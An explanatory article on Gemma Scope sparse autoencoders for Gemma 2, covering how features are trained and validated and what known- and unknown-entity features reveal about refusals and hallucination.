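# What Gemma Scope features have shown about how Gemma 2 behaves

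## Gemma 2, Gemma Scope and how a feature becomes a finding

Gemma Scope is a collection of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small neural networks that rewrite a language model's internal activity as a sum of parts, called features, that people can try to interpret. Google DeepMind released it on 31 July 2024 for Gemma 2, its family of open language models from the same year. Researchers have used these features to explain when Gemma 2 invents facts, refuses a request, switches language or appears to reason. The value of such an explanation depends on how the features were produced and how researchers checked them.

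### Gemma 2 and its residual stream

Gemma 2 comes in three sizes, 2B, 9B and 27B, named for their approximate parameter counts in billions. The Gemma Team's technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024), lists 26 layers for the 2B model, 42 for the 9B and 46 for the 27B. The 2B model has about 2.6 billion parameters including the table that turns words into vectors, so some papers call it 2.6B. Google trained the 27B model by ordinary next-token prediction on 13 trillion tokens (words or word fragments). It trained the smaller models to match a larger model's next-token probabilities, using 8 trillion tokens for the 9B and 2 trillion for the 2B. A difference between the 2B and 27B models therefore may not come from size alone.

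Each size exists as a base model and a chat model. The base model has only been pre-trained on text, most of it English. The chat model, which many papers call "instruction-tuned" or "IT", is the base model after further training on sample answers and human preferences between answers. To reduce invented facts, the Gemma Team included examples that encourage hedging and refusal. Any claim about why a chat model declines a question needs to take this training into account.

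Inside the model, every token position carries a vector: 2,304 numbers in the 2B model, 3,584 in the 9B and 4,608 in the 27B. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each position on its own. Both read the vector and add their output to it:

x after the layer = x before the layer + attention output + MLP output

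Earlier layers affect later ones only through this vector, so it is the natural place to look for the results of earlier computation. Reading it one number at a time does not work well, because a single neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, under which a model represents far more concepts than its vectors have dimensions by giving each concept a direction. This works as long as only a few concepts are present at once. *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google DeepMind's release announcement, gives the example of a model that needs the concept of relativity for a question about Einstein but probably not for a text about omelettes. An SAE is an attempt to recover these directions without a list of concepts chosen in advance.

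### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE turns an activation vector x into a long list of feature strengths f, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds x from that list. In slightly simplified notation, the two steps that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, define are:

f = JumpReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

W and b make up the encoder, D and c the decoder. Each column of D is a direction of length 1, and the full set of columns is the dictionary. The reconstruction x̂ is the constant c plus a weighted sum of a few of these directions. The number of columns is the dictionary's width. A feature is one direction together with its strength on a given token, and it "fires" when that strength is above zero. (Lieberum and colleagues write "latent" for this, to keep the learned direction apart from whatever concept the model may really use.)

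The JumpReLU function acts on each entry z of Wx + b, with a separate learned threshold θ for each feature:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z is above θ, and 0 otherwise

Older SAEs used the plain ReLU, which cuts off only negative values. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues explain the drawback in *Jumping Ahead* (2024). The encoder's value is often somewhat above zero even when the concept is absent. With a ReLU, the only way to remove this noise is to lower b, which also lowers the reading when the concept is present. If the noise reaches 2.6 and a true case gives 5, lowering b by 2.6 removes the noise but reduces the true reading to 2.4. A threshold of 2.8 removes the noise and leaves the true reading at 5.

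Training minimises a loss with two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is λ times the number of features that fire on the token. The dictionary's L0 is the average number of features that fire per token, measured over many tokens.

A toy case with two dimensions and three directions shows the trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active features. Let the directions be d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), and let the encoder measure how far x points along each. For x = (3, 1), the encoder values are 3, 1 and 2.6. With thresholds of 1, 1.5 and 2.8, only d₁ fires, so the reconstruction is (3, 0) and the squared error is 1. At λ = 0.5, the loss is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. If the threshold of d₂ is lowered to 0.5, d₂ also fires, the reconstruction is perfect and the loss falls to 2 × 0.5 = 1. At λ = 2, however, the loss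 is 3 with one feature and 4 with two. Activating another feature on a token lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than λ.

Training the thresholds takes a trick, because the loss moves in jumps as θ changes and so has no useful slope. Rajamanoharan and colleagues noticed that the *average* loss over many activations does have one:

slope of the average loss in θ = (E − λ) · p

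E is the average extra error from silencing the feature on activations at the threshold, and p is the density of encoder values there. Both estimates come from values in a narrow window around θ. If E is smaller than λ, the threshold goes up, which is the same trade-off as in the toy case.

In the toy case, the vector (3, 1) equals 3d₁ + 1d₂, but it also equals 2.25d₁ + 1.25d₃. Both descriptions are exact and use two features, so the loss cannot be used to determine which one, if either, the model works with. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how serious this problem is by training four kinds of SAE on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. When some directions were much more common than others, as is typical of real models, all four kinds explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them,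 including the JumpReLU type, recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, nearly all from the most common ones. These percentages do not carry over to Gemma 2, because the true directions occurred independently of each other and concepts in real text do not. The results still show that good reconstruction does not prove that a dictionary lists the model's own concepts.

### What the release contains

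Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at three sites in a layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after both. They covered every layer of the 2B and 9B base models, but only the residual stream at three layers of the 27B. The main release has more than 400 SAEs with more than 30 million features, many of which probably overlap. Each combination of model, site, layer and width has several versions with different L0, which brings the count to over 2,000 SAEs.

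| Model | Width | Sites | Layers (counted from 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base | 16k, 65k | attention, MLP, residual | all 26 |
| 2B base | 32k, 131k, 262k, 524k | residual | 12 |
| 2B base | 1M | residual | 5, 12, 19 |
| 9B base | 16k, 131k | attention, MLP, residual | all 42 |
| 9B base | 32k, 65k, 262k, 524k | residual | 20 |
| 9B base | 1M | residual | 9, 20, 31 |
| 27B base | 131k | residual | 10, 22, 34 |
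| 9B chat | 16k, 131k | residual | 9, 20, 31 |

Gemma Scope also includes one suite of transcoders for the 2B base model. A transcoder is a sparse network trained to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input, which lets researchers link features in one layer to features in the next.

Because there are so many dictionaries, a feature number identifies a feature only when it comes with the model, layer, site, width and L0. The public demo, for instance, uses just one of the 2,000 dictionaries. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* download page on Hugging Face lists it as the 16k residual-stream dictionary for layer 20 of the 2B model, with an L0 of 71. Finding "the idiom feature" in the demo doesn't show whether the other dictionaries contain a counterpart.

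The way the dictionaries were trained limits what studies can conclude from them. Nearly all come from base models, but most of the behaviour people want to explain (refusing, admitting ignorance, following instructions) belongs to chat models. Only the 9B chat model has its own dictionaries, at three layers, and Lieberum and colleagues trained those on ordinary pre-training documents wrapped in user and model turn markers, not on real conversations. A study of refusal in the 2B chat model therefore has to use a base-model dictionary and needs to check whether it fits. For Gemma 3, every base-model SAE has a chat-model version, according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

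The dictionaries were trained on mostly English text from the same distribution as the pre-training data of Gemma 1, the previous generation. Lieberum and colleagues measured how much worse the model predicts text when x̂ replaces x. Among the kinds of text they tried, predictions worsened most on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. They suspect this is because the training text was mostly English. Claims about features for languages other than English therefore rely on dictionaries trained on comparatively little text in those languages.

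### From a feature to a claim

Most findings about Gemma 2 come from much the same series of steps. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) completed all of them in *Do I Know This Entity?*, so their study is a good worked example. They asked whether the 2B and 9B models internally distinguish the basketball players, films, cities and songs they can recall facts about from those they cannot.

The search for a feature starts with a contrast between two sets of prompts. Ferrando and colleagues sorted entities by the model's own answers, counting an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the rest. The two sets then differ in the intended respect, but they may differ in others too. Unknown names are likely to be rarer, for example, and may break into odder tokens, so a feature for rare strings would look just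 like a feature for not knowing the entity. Ferrando and colleagues concede that the sorting is also imperfect, since a model can guess a fact right or fail to recall one about an entity it knows.

Next comes a ranking of all the features in the dictionary. For every feature, Ferrando and colleagues computed a separation score:

s = share of unknown entities on which it fires − share of known entities on which it fires

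To find a "known" feature, they reversed the signs. They ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four entity types, so that a feature for unknown films alone would rank low, and dropped features that fired on more than 2% of random tokens from general text. A high score shows that, on these prompts, a feature's firing correlates with whether the entity is known, but the top feature could still have scored high by chance because it was picked from so many. In a bad case, where 16,384 features each fired at random on half of all prompts, independently of one another, the best of them would typically score about 0.4 by chance with 50 prompts per set.

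In a dictionary with tens of thousands of features, some feature will match almost any contrast to some degree. Real dictionaries give some sign of this. Korznikov and colleagues trained their own dictionaries (not Gemma Scope ones) of 73,728 features on layer 12 of the 2B model. In one version they froze the encoder weights at random values, so training could adjust little more than the thresholds and the decoder. They then looked for the single feature that best picked out a concept such as a profession or a programming language. The frozen version reached an accuracy of 0.65, against 0.70 for a fully trained dictionary and 0.50 for guessing.

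The next step is to describe what the top feature stands for. Because there are millions of features, another language model usually writes the first description. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open pipeline for this and tried it on the Gemma Scope dictionaries for the 9B model, among others. For each feature, they showed Llama 3.1 70B about 40 text snippets with the firing tokens marked and asked for a short description. A scoring model then had to use only that description to tell snippets where the feature fires from snippets where it doesn't. Neuronpedia, the website for browsing Gemma Scope features, takes its default labels from the small model GPT-4o-mini, according to *SAEExplainer* (2026), and also has some from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

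A feature's label depends on which text snippets were chosen for writing it. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based on the snippets that activate a feature most strongly are often specific but fail on weaker cases, while labels based on an even sample from the whole range can be too broad to be useful. Some features have no simple description in terms of the text that activates them, such as one they found in a 131k dictionary for layer 32 of the 9B model, which makes the model produce words related to reputation. For such features, they propose scoring the label against what the model writes when someone turns the feature up.

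A label can also hide cases where a concept is present but the feature does not fire. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope*, the project's current web page, describes a feature as a detector that fires "whenever" the model recognises a concept. Snippets on which a feature fires cannot support that "whenever", because they leave out any cases where it should have fired but did not. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for such cases in the 1M dictionary for layer 12 of the 2B model. They had a language model write ten new texts resembling each feature's snippets and counted how often the feature fired on them. Of 1,347 features with excellent label scores, 82 (about 6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The sample was favourable, because they had started from 10,000 features and kept 2,061, leaving out those that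 fired too rarely or did not fire on shortened versions of their own snippets.

Up to this point everything is correlation. To get at causes, researchers intervene on the model while it runs. Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction d to the residual stream:

x ← x + αd

Papers use "ablation" for different kinds of removal. One subtracts only the feature's own contribution, its strength times d. Another removes x's entire component along d, x ← x − (x·d)d, which also removes part of any other feature whose direction overlaps with d. In the toy dictionary above, ablating d₁ this way would also remove the first coordinate of d₃. Ferrando and colleagues made this broader removal permanent by editing every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along d.

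If steering changes the behaviour, the direction is sufficient to produce the change at that strength. Ferrando and colleagues used values of α between 400 and 550 in the 2B chat model, about twice the length of the whole residual vector at the layers concerned. Steering that strongly can show how later layers respond when the direction overwhelms everything else, but it reveals much less about what the direction does at its normal strength. Paulo and colleagues add that any strong enough intervention looks interpretable because it forces the model into the same output every time, and they compare interventions only at equal strength. Ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on the direction, but not whether the edit also damaged other things.

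The usual control is to repeat the steering with random features. Ferrando and colleagues used ten, at the same layer and with the same α. If the chosen feature has a much larger effect than the random ones, the effect is not just the result of pushing the model hard. The control cannot show that the dictionary has found a unit the model itself uses. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether dictionaries could be used to swap one fact about an entity while leaving its other facts alone. Dictionaries whose directions had to stay close to random starting points scored 0.73, and fully trained ones scored 0.72. I would not read too much into the tie, because "close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which still lets a direction turn far enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with any target. With directions completely frozen, the score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Learning the directions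 therefore helps, but a successful edit is weaker evidence for the learned directions than it seems.

### Tests that a claim can pass

Studies stop at different points in this process, so a claim that looks strong on one test may never have been put through another. Six tests cover most of what can go wrong.

1. Selectivity. The feature fires on the concept and stays silent on its near neighbours, on general text and on whatever else separates the two prompt sets. It should also fire on most instances of the concept, which a label score does not guarantee.

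2. Causal effect. Steering or ablation changes the behaviour in the predicted direction, and by more than random features do at the same strength. The rest of the model's output should stay intact.

3. Held-out data. The researchers pick the feature on one set of prompts and measure it on another. Ferrando and colleagues split their entities 50/10/40 into a part for finding features, a part for choosing α and a part for testing. Prompts from a different source make a harder test than a random split, because a split preserves any quirk in how the researchers built the prompts.

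4. A simpler baseline. The standard rival is a linear probe, a classifier trained with labels directly on x: it learns a weight vector w and a cutoff, and answers "yes" when w·x exceeds the cutoff. Simpler still is the difference between the average activations on the two prompt sets, which also serves as a direction for steering. If either does as well as the feature on the same data, the dictionary may still have helped somebody notice the concept, but the feature is not the better tool.

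5. Another dictionary. A feature that reflects the model should have a counterpart when the width, the L0 or the random starting point changes. Gemma Scope allows a thorough check of width at layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B, where there are seven widths. Other layers of those models have two or three. For the 27B there is one, so only the L0 can vary.

6. Another model. The finding holds in a different size, in the chat model as well as the base model, or in a different family. Ferrando and colleagues repeated their study on Llama 3.1 8B, made by Meta, with a separate suite of SAEs. Agreement between the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 counts for less, since the two share a tokenizer, an architecture and a training method.

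## Features for known and unknown entities, and their link to hallucination

A language model hallucinates when it writes fluent text that is false or unsupported by anything it has learned. Questions about obscure people, films and places often cause this, because a model without the answer can either say so or make one up. Gemma 2 does both. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) asked the 2B chat model 400 questions about unfamiliar entities, and it declined to answer 33% of them.

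Ferrando and colleagues proposed that Gemma 2 represents whether it recognises an entity, with one Gemma Scope feature for "known" and another for "unknown". They also proposed that chat training taught the model to use this signal when deciding whether to refuse. The evidence for the two features has held up better than the evidence that the chat model relies on them.

### Choosing the two features

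Ferrando and colleagues took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a free online database. Each entity came with several facts, such as a player's birthplace, birth date and teams, or a film's director, screenwriter, release date, genre, running time and cast. They turned these facts into unfinished sentences ("The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by") and had the 2B and 9B base models complete them. They accepted any completion that roughly matched the true answer, allowing for small differences in spelling.

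An entity counted as "known" if the model answered at least two questions about it correctly and "unknown" if it answered none correctly, so the labels are rough. A model that guesses "pop" for every song will get some genres right. Three of the four facts about a city (population, elevation and coordinates) are numbers, which are hard to get right even for a familiar city.

The researchers read the features at the last token of the name, the first point at which the model has seen all of it. They then picked the feature, from any layer, with the best worst-case separation score across the four types. An illustration with invented numbers shows what this rule does for an "unknown" detector. Each cell gives the share of unknown entities on which the feature fires minus the share of known ones:

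| | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 70% − 10% = 0.60 | 65% − 15% = 0.50 | 60% − 20% = 0.40 | 65% − 10% = 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Feature B | 85% − 5% = 0.80 | 95% − 5% = 0.90 | 30% − 20% = 0.10 | 80% − 20% = 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Feature B has the better average, but it barely separates known cities from unknown ones. It may respond to some property of titles and personal names that has little to do with what the model can recall. The rule therefore selects feature A.

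In the 2B model, the best separation scores rise through the early layers, peak around layer 9 and then level off. The features that work across all four types are also in the middle layers, and the 9B model shows a similar pattern. The top features in the 2B model are feature 7957 at layer 13 for known entities and feature 11898 at layer 15 for unknown ones. Ferrando and colleagues number the residual stream by the layer it enters, so their layer 15 corresponds to layer 14 in Gemma Scope, as Che and Li point out.

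### What makes the features fire

Some of the published examples are real names and titles paired with slightly altered versions. The known feature fires on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", while the unknown feature fires on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The unknown feature can't just be detecting strange spelling, because "20 Angry Men" consists of common words. However, the researchers picked these few examples, and in broader tests the features separate known from unknown entities less clearly.

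To test the features on names the models were less likely to know, Ferrando and colleagues collected 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff, which they give as August 2024. In the 2B model, the unknown feature fired on 53% of the titles and the known feature on 6%. In the 9B model, the figures were 55% and 22%. The unknown feature fired more often than the known feature in both models, as expected, but it failed to fire on nearly half of the titles. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some titles may have appeared in older text. Even so, the unknown feature's failure to fire is poor evidence that the model recognises a name.

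Che and Li tested both features in the 2B chat model on 800 entities that had not been used to select them. They report the AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random entity of the right kind above a random one of the wrong kind, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The known feature scored 0.874 and the unknown feature 0.745. Both features therefore still distinguish known from unknown entities when carried over from the base model to the chat model, but the unknown feature, on which most of the refusal experiments depend, is the weaker detector.

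Ferrando and colleagues conclude that the predictability of a token can't alone explain either feature. Predictability was an obvious alternative explanation because a model that has read "12 Angry" can easily predict "Men", but can't easily predict the last piece of an unfamiliar name. To test it, they compared each feature's activation on general web text with the probability the model had given to the token. In the 2B model, the correlation was 0.067 for the known feature and 0.000 for the unknown one.

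That conclusion is safer for the unknown feature than for the known one. The known feature fires on only 0.6% of tokens, and a feature that rare cannot correlate strongly with something that varies across all tokens. If we treat the feature as simply on or off, even a correlation of 0.067 over all tokens means that the tokens it fires on would be almost 0.9 standard deviations more predictable than the rest. Part of the known feature's score may therefore come from predictability. There is no such sign in the unknown feature's correlation, although Ferrando and colleagues did notice that the tokens it fires on tend to be somewhat less predictable.

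Detection results also depend on the kind of unknown entity tested. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, gave the 2B chat model 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 matched questions about real ones. A linear probe separated the two sets perfectly from layer 5 onwards. But the length of the name's input embedding, the vector for a token before any layer processes it, was enough to separate them with 83% accuracy. Invented names are easy to spot because they tend to contain unusual tokens, so a detector that succeeds on them may not be measuring what the model can recall.

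Galeone and colleagues also made a harder comparison, between well-known and obscure entities that all exist. The output of a single attention head at layer 9 separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993. The model therefore seems to carry a graded signal of familiarity, which fits the middle-layer peak that Ferrando and colleagues found. However, Galeone and colleagues used small samples, mostly 20 to 55 questions per condition, and this result comes from an attention head, not a Gemma Scope feature.

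### Steering the chat model into refusing

To test whether the features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues turned the unfinished sentences into questions for the chat model ("Who directed the movie 12 Angry Men?"). They added the feature's direction at the last token of the entity's name and at the tokens that close the user's turn. In a sample of 100 questions about unknown entities, they counted knowledge refusals, in which the model declines because it lacks information, not for safety reasons. They identified these refusals with a list of stock phrases, such as a statement that the model has no access to real-time information.

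In the 2B chat model, steering with the unknown feature raised refusals to nearly 100% for all four entity types, while steering with random features did not. Steering with the known feature lowered refusals only slightly on average, though in one example it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a made-up player, when the unsteered model had declined the question. Removing the unknown direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals. The 9B chat model showed the same pattern with smaller effects.

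Che and Li replicated the main result on a larger sample. They used 400 questions, a steering strength of α = 400 and a language model as judge, whose refusal verdicts agreed well with those of two human readers (a balanced accuracy of 0.94 on 574 replies). Steering with the unknown feature raised refusals from 33% to 79%, with gains of between 42 and 52 percentage points for every entity type. When they instead counted refusals in the same replies by matching the original stock phrases, the rate after steering was 92.3%, so part of the original "nearly 100%" comes from the scoring method. Phrase matching can count a hedged reply as a refusal even if it supplies an answer, whereas their judge counts such a reply as an answer.

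Stronger steering does not always produce more refusal. Ferrando and colleagues asked the 2B model for the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player it does not know. Without steering, the model answered Berlin. At a steering strength of α = 100 it answered Germany, and from 200 to 400 it declined to answer. At 500, which is within the range used in the main experiment, it started to describe him as a professional soccer player. At 700 and above, most replies began with stray characters or word fragments. One question cannot establish how refusal changes with steering strength, but these replies suggest that the range chosen for the main experiment is close to the point where the model's text breaks down.

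### Readings in the normal range

Whether the feature normally has this effect depends on how far steering pushes it. Che and Li measured this for the unknown feature in the 2B chat model. On questions about unknown entities, the feature's reading before the JumpReLU threshold has a median of 4.8 and never exceeds 31.7. Each unit added along the feature's direction raises the reading by about 0.28, so steering at α = 400 gives:

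4.8 + 400 × 0.2825 ≈ 118

This is almost four times the highest value that any unedited question produced.

To test values in the normal range, Che and Li set the reading directly, at the last token of the name only. On 400 new questions about unknown entities, the unedited model declined to answer 37.0%. With the reading set to 15.5, close to the top 5% of natural values, it declined 38.5%. The 95% interval for that 1.5-point change runs from −1.2 to 4.2, so the edit may have had no effect. With the reading set to about 118, the rate rose to 49.0%.

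In the last figure, refusals rose by only 12 points, compared with 46 under the published steering, even though the reading at the name was the same. The main difference is that the published steering also steers the tokens after the name, up to the end of the prompt. Much of its effect therefore seems to come from these later tokens, which hold the end of the question and the turn markers. This is odd for a feature that is supposed to represent information about the name.

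The feature is usually somewhat active on unknown entities already, so raising it further in this test may add little. Che and Li avoided this problem in a second experiment by swapping values between questions. They matched 148 questions about known entities with 148 of the same type about unknown ones. The chat model declined 30.4% of the first group and 58.1% of the second, a gap of 27.7 points. If the unknown feature carried the information behind this gap, copying its value from a question about an unknown entity into the matching question about a known one should make the model decline more often, and the reverse copy should make it decline less often. They made both swaps with each feature and with a simpler direction, which was the difference between the average activations for unknown and known entities, measured on a separate set.

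| What they copied | Into which questions | Change in refusals (points) | Share of the gap | 95% interval for the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown feature | known | +3.4 | 12% | −10% to 34% |
| Unknown feature | unknown | −2.0 | 7% | −12% to 29% |
| Known feature | known | +1.4 | 5% | −15% to 24% |
| Known feature | unknown | −5.4 | 20% | 0% to 39% |
| Difference of averages | known | +7.4 | 27% | 12% to 42% |
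| Difference of averages | unknown | −16.9 | 61% | 46% to 77% |

The intervals are wide, so either feature could still account for a fifth or even a third of the gap, but they rule out either one accounting for most of it at this point in the model. The simpler baseline, the difference of averages, accounts for more of the gap, especially when it replaces the value in questions about unknown entities. Information about familiarity at the name therefore does affect the chat model's behavior, but the two Gemma Scope features capture only part of it.

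Even the difference of averages captures only part of the signal. Che and Li edited layer 8 to push the unknown questions towards "known", which reduced refusals from 86 to 64. When they kept this edit in place but restored the direction's normal value at layer 15, only 2 of the 22 lost refusals came back, so the rest of the effect must have reached the output by other routes.

Another weakness of the labels is that they match the chat model's refusals only loosely, because they come from how the base model completed sentences. The chat model declined almost a third of the questions about "known" entities and answered many of those about "unknown" ones.

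To check their method, Che and Li fitted a direction for refusing on instruction, using pairs of prompts that told the 2B chat model either to answer or to refuse. Setting this direction to its normal value for refusals, at a single token, raised refusals by 29 points on 100 new prompts. An edit of this size can therefore change behaviour, so the size of the edits alone does not explain the weak results for the entity features.

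These results may be compatible with the large drop in refusals that Ferrando and colleagues saw after editing the weights, because the two edits differ greatly in scope. The weight edit acts at every layer and token, whereas Che and Li changed one token at one layer. In Che and Li's check with the refusal direction, setting it to zero at one token lowered refusals by 5 points, but removing it everywhere lowered them by 45. The unknown direction could likewise matter across the whole model even if its value at the name matters little. The weight edit also affects features with overlapping directions, and Ferrando and colleagues compared only the steering with random features, not the weight edit. The weight edit remains the best evidence that the chat model depends on the direction, but it can't show that the model depends on it *as* a signal about unknown entities.

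Galeone and colleagues also found that signals that detect invented entities did not steer refusals as expected. A different Gemma Scope feature, number 15356 at layer 22, fired on 88% of their invented entities and none of the real ones, but multiplying its strength by up to 50 did not change how often the 2B chat model refused. They also took the difference between average activations for invented and real entities at the last token of the prompt. This difference separated the two sets perfectly, yet adding it made the model refuse less and invent more. Che and Li took the corresponding difference at the name, and it pushed refusals in the expected direction, so the position where the direction is read evidently matters as much as the contrast that defines it.

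They had more success with directions built from the model's output vocabulary. They first contrasted cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", with confident ones, such as "The", and then turned the resulting direction by 15 degrees towards one for refusing. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% on 30 questions about obviously invented things, and from 13% to 60% on 30 about plausible inventions such as the "Treaty of Valmora". The change caused a wrongful refusal on only one of 55 questions about real things. They interpret this as partly closing a gap between what the model detects and what it does. However, the test did not compare the turned direction with the unturned one, and in an earlier trial with 20 invented entities the two differed by a single answer (85% against 90%). The test does establish the less surprising result that a direction close to words like "Unfortunately" makes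 the 2B chat model decline more often.

The difference between what a feature detects and what steering it changes may not be unique to Gemma 2. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino reports a feature in Qwen3.6-27B that distinguishes known from unknown entities but has no effect on refusals when steered alone.

### A possible route through attention

Ferrando and colleagues also propose how the features could act, building on earlier work on how language models recall facts. In "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", early attention heads combine the parts of the title at its last token. Later heads, at the end of the sentence, attend to that token and extract the attribute needed to complete the sentence.

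To find these later heads in Gemma 2, the researchers used activation patching. They ran the model on a sentence about a known entity, saved one internal activation, and inserted it into a run on a sentence about an unknown entity. The more this restored the right answer's lead over the wrong one, the more that activation mattered:

recovered share = lead of the right answer after patching ÷ its lead in the original run

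Two attention heads stood out in the 2B model, head 5 at layer 18 and head 3 at layer 20. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, the first promotes words such as "Clippers" and "Raptors", and the second promotes words such as "NBA" and "basketball". Both attend more to the name when the entity is known.

An attention head computes a vector called a key from the residual stream at each token, and the key partly determines how much the head attends to that token. Changing the stream at an entity's name can therefore make later heads attend to the name more or less. Steering with the unknown feature reduced their attention to the name, even for known entities, and steering with the known feature increased it. The proposed mechanism is that the unknown feature reduces attention to names for which the model has no information to retrieve.

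Ferrando and colleagues compared these changes in attention with those from ten random features, using 100 prompts and averaging over the later heads. In the 2B model, the known feature raised attention significantly more than all ten random features, and the unknown feature lowered it more than nine. In the 9B model, the known feature's effect again exceeded all ten, but the unknown feature's effect exceeded only one, while that of the second-best unknown feature exceeded nine. The evidence for the mechanism is therefore good in the 2B model, but in the 9B model it depends on the choice of unknown feature.

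These tests used α = 100, much less than the refusal experiments did. By the conversion that Che and Li measured, this adds about 28 to the unknown feature's activation, raising it to 33 on a typical question, just above the natural maximum. The attention result is therefore less likely to be an artifact of extreme steering. But it does not fully explain the refusals. Less attention to the name explains why the model might fail to recall a fact, but the model could then invent one instead of refusing. To test whether the drop in attention causes the refusals, one would have to steer with the unknown feature while holding the attention of these heads fixed, and see whether the refusals disappear. Ferrando and colleagues did not report such a test.

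If these features act through attention, that may also explain why Galeone and colleagues found no effect from their feature at layer 22. The heads at layers 18 and 20 run before it, so the feature can indicate that a name is unfamiliar but can't influence how those heads process the name.

The circuit may also involve more than two features and two heads. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, describes informal tests with the Gemma Scope transcoders on the 2B base model. After "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model gave "basketball" a probability of 72.8%. For the invented "Michael Batkin", it gave "basketball" 3.4%, and its top answer was golf. The Jordan prompt activated 4,697 transcoder features that the Batkin prompt did not. Adding them to the Batkin prompt at twice their strength raised "basketball" to 12.5% and made it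 the top answer. At five times their strength, the probability fell to 1.6%.

The post presents this as proof that entity-recognition features can cause hallucination, but the 4,697 features must include many for basketball itself, so the test does not separate recognising Jordan from knowing his sport. Removing all of them from the Jordan prompt lowered "basketball" by about 30 points, and removing as many random features lowered it by about 29. Another test removed only the 106 features that fired for Jordan, Obama and Einstein and for none of their invented counterparts. The drop was 1.8 points, compared with 7.0 for 535 random features, which the post takes as a sign that the shared features are not specific to recognition. Per feature, though, the 106 had a slightly larger effect than the random ones (0.017 points against 0.013). None of these results suggests a small recognition circuit,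 but the controls are too uneven to rule one out.

### Asking the model what it knows

A refusal is only indirect evidence of whether a model recognises a name, so Ferrando and colleagues also asked the model outright, "Are you sure you know the movie 12 Angry Men? Answer yes or no." They measured the difference between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No", then steered at the last token of the name.

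The unsteered 2B model leaned towards "Yes" even for entities it had got every fact wrong about. Steering with the unknown feature on known entities reduced the lead of "Yes" over "No", and steering with the known feature on unknown entities increased it, though only slightly. The 9B model behaved similarly. The features therefore have some influence on what the model reports about itself, as well as on whether it declines to answer.

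Without steering, the model tends to answer that it knows the names in both groups, even though one of its features distinguishes the groups reasonably well. Its answer to this question therefore makes little use of the information in that feature. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the features amount to a limited form of self-knowledge. Given this test, it seems more accurate to say that the model contains information about its own recall, which its answers only partly reflect.

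### Recognising a name and knowing a fact

Even a perfect entity detector would miss many hallucinations, because a model can recognise a film and still be wrong about its screenwriter. A film in the dataset can have up to six kinds of facts and is labelled "known" if the model gets two right, so the known feature can fire correctly on a film even if the model gets most of the facts about it wrong. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) makes this objection to the whole approach. An unfamiliar name can be apparent after a few tokens, because the model has seldom or never seen that combination, but a forgotten fact is harder to detect because it lies in the connection between an entity and a relation. The paper therefore uses the model's probabilities for the answer's tokens to label each fact as known or forgotten, and looks for the signal at the end of the prompt instead of at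 the name.

Che and Li provide direct evidence of the difference in the 2B chat model. They wrote 500 pairs of questions that differ only in what they call the entity, such as the computer game "Battlefield Play4Free" and its abbreviation "BFP4F". Using the common name raised the model's accuracy by 11.2 percentage points and increased the activation of the known-entity feature. When they copied that higher activation into the question with the rare name, accuracy changed by −0.2 points, with an interval from −2.0 to 1.6. Copying the entire residual stream at the same place raised accuracy by 10.6 points, nearly as much as using the common name.

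Everything the model needed to answer better was therefore present at the name, but the known feature did not supply it. This agrees with the recall mechanism above, in which the later heads need information to fetch. A stronger signal that the name is familiar cannot provide that information, such as the genre of a game. This also explains how steering with the known feature could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. The edit made the model act as if it recognised him without adding any true information to recall.

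*Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) uses features for known and unknown entities as a core part of a method for unlearning, which means removing selected knowledge from a model. It finds these features by contrasting known entities, such as Harry Potter, with unknown ones, which are computer-generated names. If an edit makes the features mark Harry Potter as unknown, the model may decline to talk about him while still storing the facts. Checking that the facts are gone requires testing for them directly, including under other names for the same entity.

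## Features that signal uncertainty or an unanswerable question

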